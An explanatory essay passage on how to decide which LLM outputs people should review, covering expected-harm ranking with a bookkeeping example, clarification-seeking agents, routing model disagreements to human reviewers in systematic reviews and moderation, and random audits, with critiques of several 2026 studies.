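A review is worthwhile when the expected harm of leaving an item unchecked, meaning the chance of an error times the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of checking. When time is short, the reviewer should start with the items that have the most expected harm per minute. Suppose a bookkeeper has 30 minutes for these invented items and corrects every error found:

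| Item | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Minutes to check | Expected harm | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment purchase | 5% | £4,000 | 10 | £200 | £20 |
| Foreign invoice | 20% | £500 | 5 | £100 | £20 |
| Sales tax category | 30% | £600 | 15 | £180 | £12 |
| Old unmatched receipt | 60% | £200 | 20 | £120 | £6 |
| Courier match | 50% | £40 | 5 | £20 | £4 |

A bookkeeper who starts with the most suspicious items will check the receipt and the courier match, then spend the last five minutes on the foreign invoice. This removes £240 of expected harm. Checking the first three items in the table also takes 30 minutes but removes £480. Checking the equipment purchase is among the best uses of time even though it is 95% likely to be right, and a flag based on suspicion alone would probably miss it. In a chain of subtasks, the harm should include the cost of redoing any later work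 that uses the result.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply similar reasoning to content moderation, where an LLM decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They estimate that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. By the rule above, a person should check only decisions that are at least 64% likely to be wrong. Their own cost formula favors review from 32%, because it counts the harm of an error twice, once as a cost when the system misses it and again as a saving when a reviewer catches it.

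Some errors are also easier to fix than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying the chance of error by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the effort of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by this score both selected almost only wrong answers, but about 43 of those selected by risk were correctable, compared with 102 of those selected by the score.

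The errors were planted, and the team assigned how easy each type was to correct. Its ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did, because severe errors tended to be harder to correct. Park and colleagues give no credit for withholding a wrong answer without correcting it. Withholding it is often the most important thing a reviewer can do in a divided task, since it keeps the error out of later subtasks.

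All these rankings need an estimate of how likely each item is to be wrong, and the estimates can be poor. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, reviewers could check 20% of answers. Selecting those answers using signals from the model's output caught 7–25% of the model's confident errors, while selecting them at random would have caught about 20%. Using signals from the model's activations caught 26–40%.

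Even a good ranking may leave reviewers with a lot to read. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked an LLM's reconstruction of cancer treatment histories. To reduce the remaining error rate to 5%, they had to review 82% of patients when going in random order, 62% when starting with the LLM's least confident answers, and 45% when using the paper's selection method. The LLM's confidence mostly reflected the length of a patient's treatment history.

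### Hard or unclear?

A stronger model may be able to do a subtask that is hard but fully specified, so LEASH hands it the tasks that its small model seems likely to fail. But if the request leaves out a detail, a stronger model can only guess it. Someone who asks for "a shirt" has to supply the size and colour. In the ledger example, only the firm can say whether it pays the courier's oldest invoice first.

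In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report these two kinds of doubt separately. Before each action, the agent rated its confidence in the action and how incomplete the request was, from 0 (nothing missing) through 0.5 (at least one detail left open) to 1 (critical details missing). If it rated incompleteness at 0.5 or above, it had to ask the user. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks and removed details from half of the requests. When an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version.

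This raised the average F1 score for asking at the right time on the household tasks to 0.68, which is 73% higher than for agents that gave a single confidence score. But half of the tasks called for a question, so an agent that always asked would have scored 0.67. On the shopping tasks the average was only 0.46. GPT-5.1 asked about roughly a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its questions on the shopping tasks were about complete requests. Separate ratings are a sensible design, but these models couldn't produce them reliably from a prompt alone.

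The extra ratings may also have distracted the agents. Across all of Matsnev's tests, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with both. In some failures, the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

People don't always agree on when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators chose the same response in only 79 of 156 scenarios. A developer therefore has to decide which missing details matter enough to interrupt someone.

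Bachar and colleagues let the model give one of two reasons for not deciding. If the evidence is inconclusive, the post goes to a senior reviewer. If the rules don't cover the case, it goes to the people who write them, and one change to the rules may settle many later cases.

Disagreement between models often has this second cause. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that also divided people. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) applied this by revising the checklist questions that every model had answered poorly.

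### Sending disagreements to people

Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, are a natural test for this kind of routing. Traditionally, two reviewers independently copy hundreds of separate facts from the papers and then resolve any disagreements. Several teams have replaced one or both reviewers with models.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. An orthopaedic resident graded every answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

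| | Fields | GPT-5.2 fully correct | Gemini fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models got the same grade | 358 | 88% | 88% |
| The models got different grades | 26 | 50% | 42% |

Disputed fields deserve attention, but most of the problems are in other fields. Both models were wrong in 15 fields and both were only partly right in 28, while their grades differed in 26. If their answers matched whenever their grades did, 12% of the fields that no person checked would be wrong or incomplete. The true figure is probably lower, because two wrong answers can differ and so be flagged. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their table give 88.3%.

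Using more models allows a stricter rule for accepting answers. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used up to eight small open models to decide whether each of 1,020 clinical trials had tested a drug. The system accepted an answer only if enough models gave it, and left the other trials to people. The figures for models are medians over different combinations of models.

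| Rule | Trials decided | Accuracy on those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models agree | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| 3 of 3 agree | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| 3 of 4 agree | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 of 5 agree | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| Two people, with a third to settle disputes | 100% | 96.3% |

The first two rows imply that the majority was right only about three-quarters of the time when three models split two to one. Sending those trials to people leaves answers that are at least as accurate as the human ones.

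However, the comparison somewhat favours the models. To correct the human labels, a reviewer re-examined the 88 trials on which at least four models had agreed on a different answer. The reviewer, who could read the models' explanations, changed 38 labels and kept 50, so the models' shared answer was wrong more often than the human label in these trials. Nobody re-examined trials where people and models might have made the same mistake.

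Some projects don't check items on which the models agree. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes 20,000 judgements about whether company reports follow accounting rules. Three models disagreed on 8,839 of them, which were prioritised for human annotation. The other 11,161 became training data without human review, including any that all three models got wrong.

That is risky where models agree but are often wrong. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found this pattern when models chose which papers to include in a review, and concluded that combining their decisions offered little benefit.

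### What reviewers need to see

Comparing answers too literally creates false alarms. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted data from 67 clinical trials. They agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment had targeted, yet their answers were 93.7–98.9% accurate. Most differences were in wording, so a reviewer who checked every one would have found very few errors. Comparing the meaning of answers would avoid many of these alarms. Human review was most needed for an error that all the models shared, which comparing their answers could not flag.

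Besides wasting time, frequent false alarms might make reviewers careless, but none of these studies measured that.

Reviewers can also trust a model too much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how well people checked AI-generated answers about a document when given the document alone, relevant passages from it, or an LLM-written explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time, but people who read explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones. A bookkeeper should therefore see the invoice and the bank line before any explanation of why they match.

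A random audit gives some protection against errors in items that raise no flag. *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* requires people to verify at least 200 AI-extracted items or 10% of the total, whichever is larger. If over 5% are wrong, the team must adjust the system and check more items. An audit of this size can detect a serious problem, but certifying a hundred-step chain would require checking thousands of items.

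Auditors also make mistakes. According to *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, error rates for a single person extracting data typically range from 15% to over 40%. In that project, people corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels they audited, largely because they had disagreed about what counted as sharing. A second reviewer and a written definition may therefore help more than a larger sample.

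Reviewers also need enough context to know what a piece of work is for. Nie and colleagues included the full problem and solution in every call because a checker that sees only one part may object to something that is correct in context. In DecoVal, the last block's requirement was the original question, so the students also knew what the whole query had to do. These results support judging one part at a time, but not hiding the rest. For example, a bookkeeper who sees only the courier's £120 payment and the invoice of 10 March will probably approve the match. If the bookkeeper also sees the list of open invoices, they could notice that an older one for £120 is still unpaid.
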